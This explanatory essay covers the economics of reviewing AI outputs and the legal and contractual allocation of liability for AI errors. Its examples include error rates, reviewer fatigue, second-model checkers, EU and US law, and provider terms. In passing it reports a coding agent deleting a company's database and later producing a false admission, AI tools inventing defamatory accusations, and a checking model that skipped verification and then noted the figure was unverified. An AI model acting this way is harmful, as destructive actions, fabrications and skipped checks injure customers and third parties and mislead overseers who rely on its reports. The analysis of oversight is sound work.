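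Random checks can find a repeated mistake much faster. If the retailer checks one chat in 1,000 the same day, the mistake will reach about 1,000 customers on average before the retailer checks a chat that contains it. By the same rule of three that applies to samples without errors, there is a 95% chance that the retailer will check such a chat before the mistake reaches 3,000 customers. If the mistake affects 200 customers a day, the average delay is five days and the average loss is $15,000. The retailer would read 1,000 chats a year, which takes about 83 hours at five minutes each.

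The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes the mistake. A reviewer who spots it only half the time would let it reach about 2,000 customers on average, and one who remembers only the old delivery policy would never spot it. Reviewers therefore need the current policy in front of them. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted its answer, so a reviewer there could have checked the answer with one click.

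## Deciding how much checking to pay for

The firm with 100,000 outputs a year, an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 90% loses $60,000 a year to errors its reviewers miss. It also has to pay the reviewers. If a check takes four minutes and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each check costs $4 and checking every output costs $400,000 a year. The checking is worth paying for because the reviewers and the missed errors together cost $460,000, while the firm would lose $600,000 to errors without any checking.

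### The break-even error rate

A check saves the firm L, but only if the output contains an error (p) and the reviewer catches it (d). Checking therefore pays when

**p × d × L > cost of one check**

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the break-even error rate, above which the firm should check. Here it is $4 / (0.9 × $300), or about 1.5%. The table shows what happens if a better model cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%.

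| Error rate | Total cost if the firm checks everything | Total cost if it checks nothing | Cheaper choice | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $460,000 | $600,000 | Check everything | 200 |
| 1% | $430,000 | $300,000 | Check nothing | 1,000 |

With the better model, the firm stops checking and saves $160,000 a year, but the number of errors that go uncaught rises from 200 to 1,000. It doesn't fall back to 200 until the error rate reaches 0.2%.

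The decision depends on the average cost of an escaped error, L, as much as on the error rate, p. A firm that has never had a tail loss might believe that L is $100 when it is really $300. It would then calculate a break-even error rate of 4.4% and stop checking work with an error rate of 2%. Its errors would cost $600,000 a year, compared with a total of $460,000 if it kept checking.

How much checking is worth paying for also depends on how long a check takes. Four minutes might be enough for a customer-service reply, but professional work takes longer to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. At $60 an hour and an error rate of 2%, a 109-minute check pays off only if an uncaught error would cost more than about $6,100.

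A firm needs evidence that its own error rate is below the break-even rate before it stops checking. If the break-even rate is 1.5%, the rule of three calls for about 200 checked outputs in a row without an error. But a model that errs 1% of the time would pass that test only about 13% of the time, so the firm needs a larger sample and a test that allows a few errors.

### Who gains when the firm stops checking

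The firm keeps the $160,000 or passes some of it on to customers in lower prices. The people who receive the 800 additional errors bear any losses that L leaves out. If each escaped error costs them $250 that the firm never has to pay, the better model raises their losses from $50,000 to $250,000 a year, and this $200,000 increase is larger than the firm's $160,000 gain.

If the firm had to pay for all the damage, L would be $550 and the break-even rate would be about 0.8%. The firm would therefore keep checking at an error rate of 1%, and the total cost to everyone would fall from $510,000 with the old model to $455,000 with the new one. The better model does harm in this example only because the firm ignores part of the loss, and liability is one way to make the firm count that part.

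### How thorough a check should be

A reviewer can read faster or slower, but the break-even rule treats a check as all or nothing. Lijo models checking as a search in which each additional minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and a missed error causes 600 minutes of later work. Checking saves time on average if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

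Above that rate, the best checking time grows slowly with the error rate, from about four minutes for a model that errs in 2% of drafts to about 12 minutes for one that errs in 10%. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review, because the reviewer spends less time on the better model's work. A better model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until its own error rate falls below 0.85%. The exact result depends on the assumption about searching, and Lijo found that this percentage changes if errors become harder or easier to find as checking continues.

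The model also implies that a firm unsure of the error rate p should guess high. When an AI errs in more than 8.5% of drafts, a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. A reviewer who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only seven minutes.

### How well people catch rare errors

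The 90% catch rate in the example is an assumption, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them, even though they knew the percentage in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

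Adding reviewers didn't help. At 10%, a majority vote of seven students missed even more cancerous cells than a single student, because a majority is usually wrong when each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

If the AI's error rate in the example were 2% and reviewers missed 51.1% of its errors, checking everything would cost about $707,000, more than the $600,000 the firm would lose by checking nothing. The students were novices looking at pictures, so that percentage doesn't predict how many errors lawyers would miss in briefs. But an error rate of 2% is also much lower than 10%.

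Epping and colleagues tested a remedy with 290 users of a medical labeling app. One picture in three had a known answer, and users got immediate feedback on whether they had labeled it correctly. Among the other pictures, 20% showed cancerous cells. When the researchers raised the share of feedback pictures showing cancerous cells from 20% to 50%, users missed fewer cancerous cells in the other pictures but raised more false alarms.

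A firm can copy this by planting known errors among the outputs and telling reviewers immediately whether they caught them. The planted errors also measure d, which most firms only guess. (Somebody has to take the missed ones out again before they reach a customer.)

Reviewers may also relax because they trust the AI. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each for mathematical ability, which the researcher knew from test scores. Some recruiters got advice from an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others from one that was right about 75% of the time, and they knew which they had. Those with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged less accurately. The difference in accuracy was clear on a ten-point scale that included the recruiters' confidence, but weaker for their yes-or-no decisions. Both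 groups did better on average than recruiters without AI.

People can also trust the AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could search the web. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. But on statements where the AI was confident, they would have been right more often if they had copied its answer. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own knowledge.

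A reviewer can therefore turn a correct output into a wrong one, a risk the break-even rule leaves out. In the example with a 2% error rate, 98,000 outputs are correct before review. If reviewers introduced errors into one in 200 of them, the 490 new errors would cost $147,000, more than the $140,000 that checking saves. A firm that measures only how many errors its reviewers catch wouldn't notice this loss.

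### Checking a sample

If every output has the same chance of error and the same stakes, checking only some of them is never the cheapest choice, because each check saves or loses the same amount on average, however many others are done. At an error rate of 2%, for example, checking half would cost $530,000, exactly midway between the cost of checking everything and the cost of checking nothing.

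A firm that has stopped checking can read a random sample of 1,000 outputs a year for $4,000 and learn whether its error rate has risen above the break-even rate. It can also discover mistakes that the AI repeats to many customers. However, the sample offers almost no protection against one-off errors, because 99% of them are in outputs that nobody reads.

### Checking by stakes

Most firms know that some outputs matter more than others. Suppose an error costs $4,100 in 5% of the firm's outputs and $100 in the rest, so the average is still $300. At an error rate of 1%, a $4 check prevents an average of $36.90 in losses on a high-stakes output and 90 cents on a routine one. If the firm checks only the high-stakes outputs, its total cost is about $135,500, less than half the $300,000 it would lose by checking nothing. At an error rate of 2%, the same policy costs $251,000, compared with $460,000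 for checking everything.

Checking by stakes works only if the firm can recognize the high-stakes outputs beforehand. A routine email may contain a filing deadline, and a rule that sorts only by document type would miss it. At an error rate of 1%, checking by stakes also lets through 955 of the 1,000 errors, 950 of them in routine outputs, so it does little for customers with small losses.

The firm can apply the same test to a single action by an AI agent. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes stopping an agent for review when the expected loss this avoids is greater than the cost of the interruption. The paper's risk score depends heavily on whether an action can be undone, and an action that only reads data scores zero. On records of 1,000 real coding tasks, the method cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Because no history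 of insurance claims exists, the researchers calculated those losses from their own rules about what damage would cost, and the 72% figure depends on how accurate those rules are.

### Using a second model

A second AI model can check every output for a few cents, with no loss of accuracy from fatigue. Its value depends mainly on whether it misses the same errors as the first model. Two checking models that each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated, but only 70% if they missed the same errors.

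Different AI models make some of the same mistakes, so a second model used as a checker will miss some of the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this overlap was greater than chance would explain. It was larger for more accurate models and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. The forecasting result probably overstates the overlap for a firm that checks facts, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

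*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) is more relevant because it tests how well AI finds mistakes. Several AI models and two commercial review tools searched ten psychology papers for 100 planted errors. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, so the others caught 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed. The seven that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when a firm pools several systems. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones.

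The error rate a firm gives the checking model also affects how much the model checks. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs with nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the model checked everything and no error escaped. When they put the rate at 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

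A firm should therefore not tell a checking model that the first model is reliable. It should also compare the price of adding a second model with the price of using a better first one. In another of Lijo's tests, a cheap model with a reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as the stronger model alone, and the drafts contained no errors for the reviewer to correct.

It is risky for people to check only the outputs that a model flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this approach for SNAP, the US food-aid program, where reviewers look for incorrect payments. When the AI's chance of flagging a detectable error fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that reached the study's target dropped from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only flagged cases, and from 27 to 25 if they also kept up their ordinary reviews.

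### Letting the AI decline

A firm can also have the AI pass questions it is unsure about to a person. If the person costs $6 per question and is always right, and a wrong answer costs $300, the AI should pass a question to the person whenever its own chance of being wrong is above 2%.

In a second round of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues let the AI judge the statements it was confident about and sent the rest to people. This got 74.9% of the statements right, compared with 72.3% when people judged every statement with the AI's help and 73.3% for the AI alone. Showing people the AI's estimate for the statements they received made almost no difference.

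The gain was small because the participants weren't very accurate on the hard cases. When the AI gave even odds, they were right 62% of the time. In an August 2026 update, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best mix of people and AI would be negligibly better than the AI alone. Specialists would presumably do better than members of the public, but a firm should test that before paying them to take over from the AI.

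Declining also depends on the AI's confidence being accurate. The researchers corrected GPT-4o's raw estimates using thousands of statements with known answers. A firm that doesn't make a similar correction using its own graded work may find that its worst errors are among the answers the AI was sure about.

### Whether verification becomes the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will limit what an economy can safely do with AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power. The cost of verifying the result is the expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result was right and divided by the expert's experience. More computing power doesn't shorten that time, which is milliseconds for an error that a compiler detects and years for a bad investment.

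A firm automates a task if automation costs less than a worker's wage, and verifies the result if verification costs less than its verification budget. These two tests sort tasks into four zones, including the Runaway Risk Zone, where automation is affordable but verification is not. Better experts don't necessarily help, since one with twice the experience and three times the wage makes verification 50% more expensive.

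The model treats the verification budget as given, but under the break-even rule the most a firm should pay for a check is p × d × L, which shrinks as AI models improve. A firm can therefore stop checking even if checks get no more expensive. The firm in the example stopped at an error rate of 1%, although a check still cost $4.

The paper's argument depends partly on how it defines verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as a software test is, the paper counts it as part of the automated work and no longer as verification. Human verification therefore stays scarce almost by definition, because any check that a machine takes over stops counting as verification. The paper does accept that AI is safe to use where checking is easy, as with mathematical proofs.

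The second assumption is that using AI to check AI carries a large penalty because both share the same blind spots. The paper doesn't measure this penalty. Suppose the firm that stopped checking at an error rate of 1% bought a second model for ten cents an output. If the model caught half the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct outputs, and staff settled every flag correctly at $4 each, the firm's total cost would fall from $300,000 to about $182,000, and the number of escaped errors from 1,000 to 500. The second model would pay for itself even if it caught only 11% of the errors. Automated checking would be worthless to a firm like this only if the blind spots overlapped almost completely, and Litvak's results suggest that they don't.

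The argument is much stronger when there is no record to check the work against. A model can check a refund answer against the refund policy, but it has no such document for checking advice on whether a company should enter a new market. If the advice leaves out an important competitor, a second model may well overlook it too, since omissions were the errors that every system in Litvak's test missed.

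Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work, because AI is taking over the routine work that experts learn from. They cite a study that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That doesn't show that the remaining experts have become worse at catching errors, which would take years to appear. But when a firm skips a check to save $4, its future reviewers also lose a little of the practice they need, and the break-even rule doesn't account for that loss.

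## Finding out who is liable to the injured party

The firm that stopped checking at an error rate of 1% saved money, but the errors it let through cost other people $250,000 a year. Whether those people can recover anything depends more on who they are and what they lost than on the AI.

Suppose a hardware chain's chatbot tells a customer that a space heater can safely run on a thin extension cord. The cord starts a fire that burns the customer's hand and damages the neighbor's house. Firefighters close the street for a week, and a café there loses $10,000 in sales. The customer and the neighbor probably have good claims against the chain, but the café probably has none.

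### Why lost money is hard to recover

The café suffered a pure economic loss, which is a loss of money that doesn't result from injury or damage to the claimant's own property. British and American courts usually won't make a careless company pay for such a loss unless it had a contract with the claimant. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, an English case of the early 1970s, builders cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It got nothing for the £1,767 in profit it lost on work it couldn't start.

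Judges keep this rule, which the café's owner might reasonably find arbitrary, mainly because financial losses spread much further than fires do. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case, a lender lost money after relying on an audit that an accounting firm had prepared for another company. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected the negligence claim because he feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A model provider with hundreds of millions of users has even more reason than an accountant to fear such liability.

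The rule doesn't block contract claims, because a customer can sue a company for breaking a promise even if the only loss is money. It also doesn't block claims for negligent misrepresentation, such as the one that succeeded against Air Canada, but courts usually limit these to a fairly small group of people whom the business expected to rely on its information. A deployer's chatbot talks to a particular customer about a particular purchase, while the provider of the underlying model knows neither. The same claim can therefore succeed against the deployer and fail against the provider.

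### What the claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, claimants have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the loss. Judge Learned Hand gave a test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

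Hand's test is the break-even rule for checking, except that it counts everyone's losses. Under it, the firm that stopped checking was negligent, because each $4 check would have prevented an average of $4.95 in losses to the firm and other people. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, though. If the other people lost only money, the firm may not have owed them a duty of care, and then a court would not consider whether it was careless.

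Product liability is stricter because the claimant usually doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In the United States, design claims are an exception in practice, because many courts ask whether the maker could have used a safer design. A model that is wrong 1% of the time isn't obviously defective, since no model is always right. The customer with the burned hand would do better to argue that the chatbot should have refused electrical questions or quoted the heater's manual.

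Defamation covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. The victim is usually a third party rather than the person who used the AI. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

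Economists have a different way of choosing the defendant. Guido Calabresi, a law professor and later a judge, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School, shows mathematically how liability rules affect the precautions people take.

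Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to answer customers, and it keeps reading "business days" as calendar days. The mistake costs each company's customers $5,000 a year, or $5 million in total. The provider could fix the model for $200,000, while each company could catch the mistake with a $2,000 filter. If customers can sue only the company they bought from, each company will buy the filter. Together they will spend $2 million to prevent a mistake the provider could have fixed for $200,000. They could try to use their contracts to make the provider fix the model, but a small company has little bargaining power.

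Other mistakes are easiest for the deployer to prevent. A retailer that changes its delivery policy can update the chatbot's documents in ten minutes, while the provider doesn't know that the policy has changed. Sometimes the user can prevent the mistake most easily. A lawyer can look up a case in two minutes, so it makes sense that courts hold lawyers responsible for their citations.

Current law follows this principle only loosely, because it sorts claims by the type of loss and by who had a contract with whom. In the business-days example, the provider may escape liability just because the customers lost money rather than suffering a physical injury.

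Shavell also showed why it matters whether a defendant is liable only for carelessness. Under a negligence rule, a deployer that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm caused by the remaining errors, so it has no reason to use the AI less often. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm too, so it will drop uses whose benefits are smaller than the harm. But strict liability may also lead victims who expect full compensation to take less care themselves.

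### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

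A vendor that sells an AI system under its own name counts as the manufacturer. If the defect lies in the provider's model, the provider can also be liable as the maker of a component. The injured person can then claim the full amount from either company. A deployer that only uses the system is not a manufacturer, but it may become one if it substantially modifies the system. None of these companies can exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), written for small Austrian businesses, explains that manufacturers also remain responsible for faulty updates and missing security updates while they control the software.

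*EU Product Liability Directive 101* lists data loss or corruption among the new types of damage and notes that the directive removes the €500 threshold for claims and the financial ceiling on liability. The directive still doesn't cover most of the losses that AI errors have caused so far.

| Result of an AI error | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A medical app miscalculates a dose and injures a patient | Yes |
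| An agent deletes a family's photos | Yes, unless the family can restore them for free |
| An agent deletes a company's bookings | No, because the data were for professional use |
| A chatbot invents a policy and a customer pays too much | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An AI summary calls an honest plumber a fraud | No |

The directive will make a company that sells an agent under its brand liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses their money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan's position, which leaves customers with the losses their own AI agents cause. PocketOS, the car rental software company whose database a coding agent deleted, could not have used the directive even if it had been in Europe.

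The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, which excludes the contents of an e-book, for example. A manufacturer could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is information too. A patient harmed by the advice would reply that the defect is in the software that produced it, and judges will have to decide who is right.

A court can help claimants prove their case by ordering the company to disclose what it knows about the product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product is defective once the claimant shows that this is likely. The company then has to rebut the presumption.

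Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by December 9, and Austria is late. According to Januschewsky, the public could comment on the draft until November 12, but on December 4 the government had still not sent a bill to parliament. A directive doesn't directly bind private companies, so an Austrian victim may have to rely on the old law for now. Austrian courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows.

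A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence under national law. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a relevant safety duty caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal later that year. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's law. France, for instance, is more willing than Germany to compensate purely financial losses.

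Some European lawmakers still want AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. A week later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back. A Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative. The comparison describes the gap poorly, because the new product rules already cover explosions but leave out people who lose money or their reputation.

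### Whether an AI system is a product in the United States

The United States has no general statute on who is liable for AI errors, and older cases can be used to argue for or against product liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. The Ninth Circuit rejected their product liability claim because the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It said that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. People can use a chatbot as a source of ideas, like a book, or as a tool, like a chart.

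The best-known AI ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit filed by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let the product liability claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas the chatbot expressed. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

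The distinction between content and design is hard to apply to a fabrication. The words are content, but they come from a design that produces false sentences at some rate. Claimants therefore have a reason to describe the problem as a missing filter or warning. Classifying AI as a product wouldn't help someone who only lost money, because American product liability also excludes most pure economic losses.

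### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). Air Canada came close to making that argument. The law's wording covers providers, vendors and deployers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) mentions self-driving vehicles, medical diagnostics and home security, but the law isn't limited to physical dangers.

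AB 316 is a modest law. The law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". A letter to the governor from the University of San Diego (2025) supported the bill on the grounds that it only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be. The claimant still has to prove everything else, including a duty of care and a loss that the law recognizes. The defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that another company was partly at fault. If the burned customer sued in California, the hardware chain could argue that the provider was at fault, but not that the model caused the harm autonomously.

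A model has no money to pay damages, so the injured party needs a person or company to sue. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Delaware officials presented a plan in July 2026 for a new kind of legal entity that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. People harmed by such a firm could sue it, but it might own very little, which is already a problem with ordinary shell companies.

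### False statements about people

People defamed by an AI system often sue the provider directly, since its product produced the statement. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users write. Law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue that it doesn't cover content that a company's own AI generates.

OpenAI won the first major US ruling on the merits of a defamation claim over AI output. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three independent reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, including that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as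 fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings, and Riehl admitted that he didn't believe the accusation, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains.

The other reasons were that Walters had not shown fault and could not recover damages. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn had argued that the company wasn't even negligent because it led the industry in reducing hallucinations and warned its users about them. Leading the industry is good evidence of care but not proof, since a whole industry can be careless. Walters made a sharper objection before the ruling, calling ChatGPT "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who spreads a rumor after admitting that it may be false (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, 2025).

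His objection is stronger when the reader does believe the rumor. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes the ruling as reassuring for developers but narrow. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge declined to follow the Georgia ruling and refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Starbuck had sued over 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including invented accusations of sexual assault. The judge noted that the Georgia court had ruled only after both sides had exchanged evidence, including evidence about the warnings. Delaware law also doesn't require the victim to show that a reader believed the statement. Starbuck had sent Google's lawyers two letters before any of the 22 statements appeared, which could help him prove that Google knew about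 the problem.

The court did not find that Google defamed anyone. In Delaware, a claim survives this early stage if success is merely possible, and Google had agreed to assume for now that an AI's output can be defamatory. Some of the allegations are also weak. Google's AI itself generated the claim that 2,843,917 people saw falsehoods about Starbuck, and the "admission" that Google had designed it to be biased against him. A model can generate such an admission on request, as the coding agent at PocketOS did.

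Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, may have a stronger case. It says Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they backed out after reading such claims on Google. One canceled a contract worth $150,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure, so it would probably have to prove only negligence.

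Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The contract price overstates the loss from a cancellation, because the company no longer has to buy and install the panels. If its profit margin were 20%, a $150,000 contract would bring in $30,000 of profit, and Wolf River would have to lose more than 800 such contracts to reach $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not decide whether Google is liable.

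In Illinois, James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that he says described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Keene's amended complaint of October 14 alleges that Google privately apologized in 2025 but that its AI kept generating new false claims about him. If he can prove that, the case will also test whether a provider can permanently correct a known falsehood, since blocking one sentence doesn't stop a model from producing a different one.

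In a judgment dated May 28, 2026, a Munich court rejected an argument from Google similar to the one that helped OpenAI. The judges found that readers of the AI Overviews had no indication that the text was unreliable, Connor reports for Deutsche Welle. Each violation of the order to stop could cost Google up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The judgment was not final when Connor wrote.

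### Should providers pay for more of the harm?

The best argument for more provider liability is that a few companies could prevent many errors at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Each knows far more about its model's weaknesses than a hardware chain using it does. A provider also usually has more money than a small vendor, which may go bankrupt before compensating anyone. If providers never pay for financial losses to strangers, they have too little reason to spend money on preventing them.

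The opposing argument is that a provider controls the model but not the stakes. It can't see whether a person will check the answer or whether the chatbot can issue a $5,000 refund. A deployer that expects the provider to pay for errors may stop limiting such refunds.

Full liability would also be hard to price. In the earlier example, an unchecked answer with a 1% chance of error causes an average loss of $5.50, counting the harm to the firm and to others. A provider that charged one cent for the answer would have to raise the price to $5.51 to cover that loss. If one answer in ten carried this risk and the rest were harmless, a provider that couldn't tell them apart would have to charge about 56 cents for every answer. People asking harmless questions would then be paying for other people's legal disputes. The provider could instead make the model refuse more questions, which would protect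 some users but deprive others of correct answers.

These objections are strong against making providers pay for every error, but much weaker against making them pay for errors they could have prevented at reasonable cost. Under this narrower rule, a provider that ignored a cheap fix for the business-day mistake would pay for the resulting losses, while a retailer that forgot to update its delivery policy would bear that loss itself. Proving which of them was at fault is difficult because the provider has the test results and the deployer has the records of how it used the model. Letting courts order both to disclose this evidence, as the new EU rules do for product claims, would help victims without making the provider pay for every error.

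A rule based on notice would also be fairly easy to follow, because a provider can investigate a specific complaint even though it can't check everything its model might say about billions of people. Once Wolf River had shown that no attorney general had sued it, for instance, Google would have had to check one claim about one company. The rule would not compensate victims for contracts they lost before discovering the falsehood, and a provider that received many complaints might suppress true statements to be safe.

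## Allocating the loss through contracts and prices

A retailer that compensates a customer for a chatbot's false answer may want to recover the money from the company that made the model. Whether it recovers any depends mostly on their contract. That contract doesn't bind the injured customer, and it doesn't have to assign the loss to whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The largest providers' standard terms leave almost all of the loss with the company that deploys the model.

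### What providers promise about accuracy

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, business customers must decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. Anthropic gives no warranty that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". Customers must also warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. A retailer that uses Claude to answer shoppers therefore breaches its contract if it doesn't tell them to check the answers, even though having to check makes the service less useful.

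In its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI made the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. It also promised that its services would work materially as the documentation describes. A customer could try to argue that a published error rate is part of the documentation, but if OpenAI measured that rate on its own test questions, it would be promising little about accuracy in anyone else's work. A version dated January 1, 2026 has replaced this agreement. The new version still excludes indirect damages such as lost profits, according to text quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.

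Google (2026) warns customers of Workspace, its office software, that the AI features may give inaccurate output and are no substitute for professional advice. Microsoft's standard warranty for an online service is that it will meet its service-level agreement, which mainly concerns uptime, so an assistant that stayed available would satisfy the warranty even if its answers were wrong.

### Why the indemnities rarely cover a false answer

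All four companies offer indemnities, which are contractual promises to pay another party's losses from a stated kind of claim. These indemnities cover intellectual property claims over AI output, mainly for copyright. If a firm publishes an AI-generated illustration and a photographer sues it for copying, the provider will normally pay for the defense and any judgment. But people who sue over a false answer usually allege misrepresentation, negligence or defamation, which the indemnities don't cover.

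This makes some sense because the provider chose the training data and is well placed to judge the copyright risk, and one successful copyright claim could frighten away all its customers. The provider knows much less about what a false answer might cost a particular business.

Even the copyright protection has gaps. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that the customer modified or combined with another company's products, and Google covers only "unmodified" output. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, applying only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes. Having a reviewer correct AI drafts helps a firm catch more errors, but on a literal reading of OpenAI's and Google's terms, the firm may lose its indemnity for the corrected drafts.

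Customers may also have to indemnify the vendor. The May 2025 agreement required the customer to cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to the customer's applications or content, and "content" included the model's outputs. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* had covered applications and inputs but not outputs. The 2025 agreement's liability cap didn't apply to indemnities, so a customer whose chatbot defamed someone could have owed OpenAI an unlimited amount if the victim sued OpenAI. Anthropic's equivalent clause covers claims over the customer's inputs and prohibited uses, but not over outputs as such. A firm choosing between models of similar quality has reason to compare these clauses as well as the prices.

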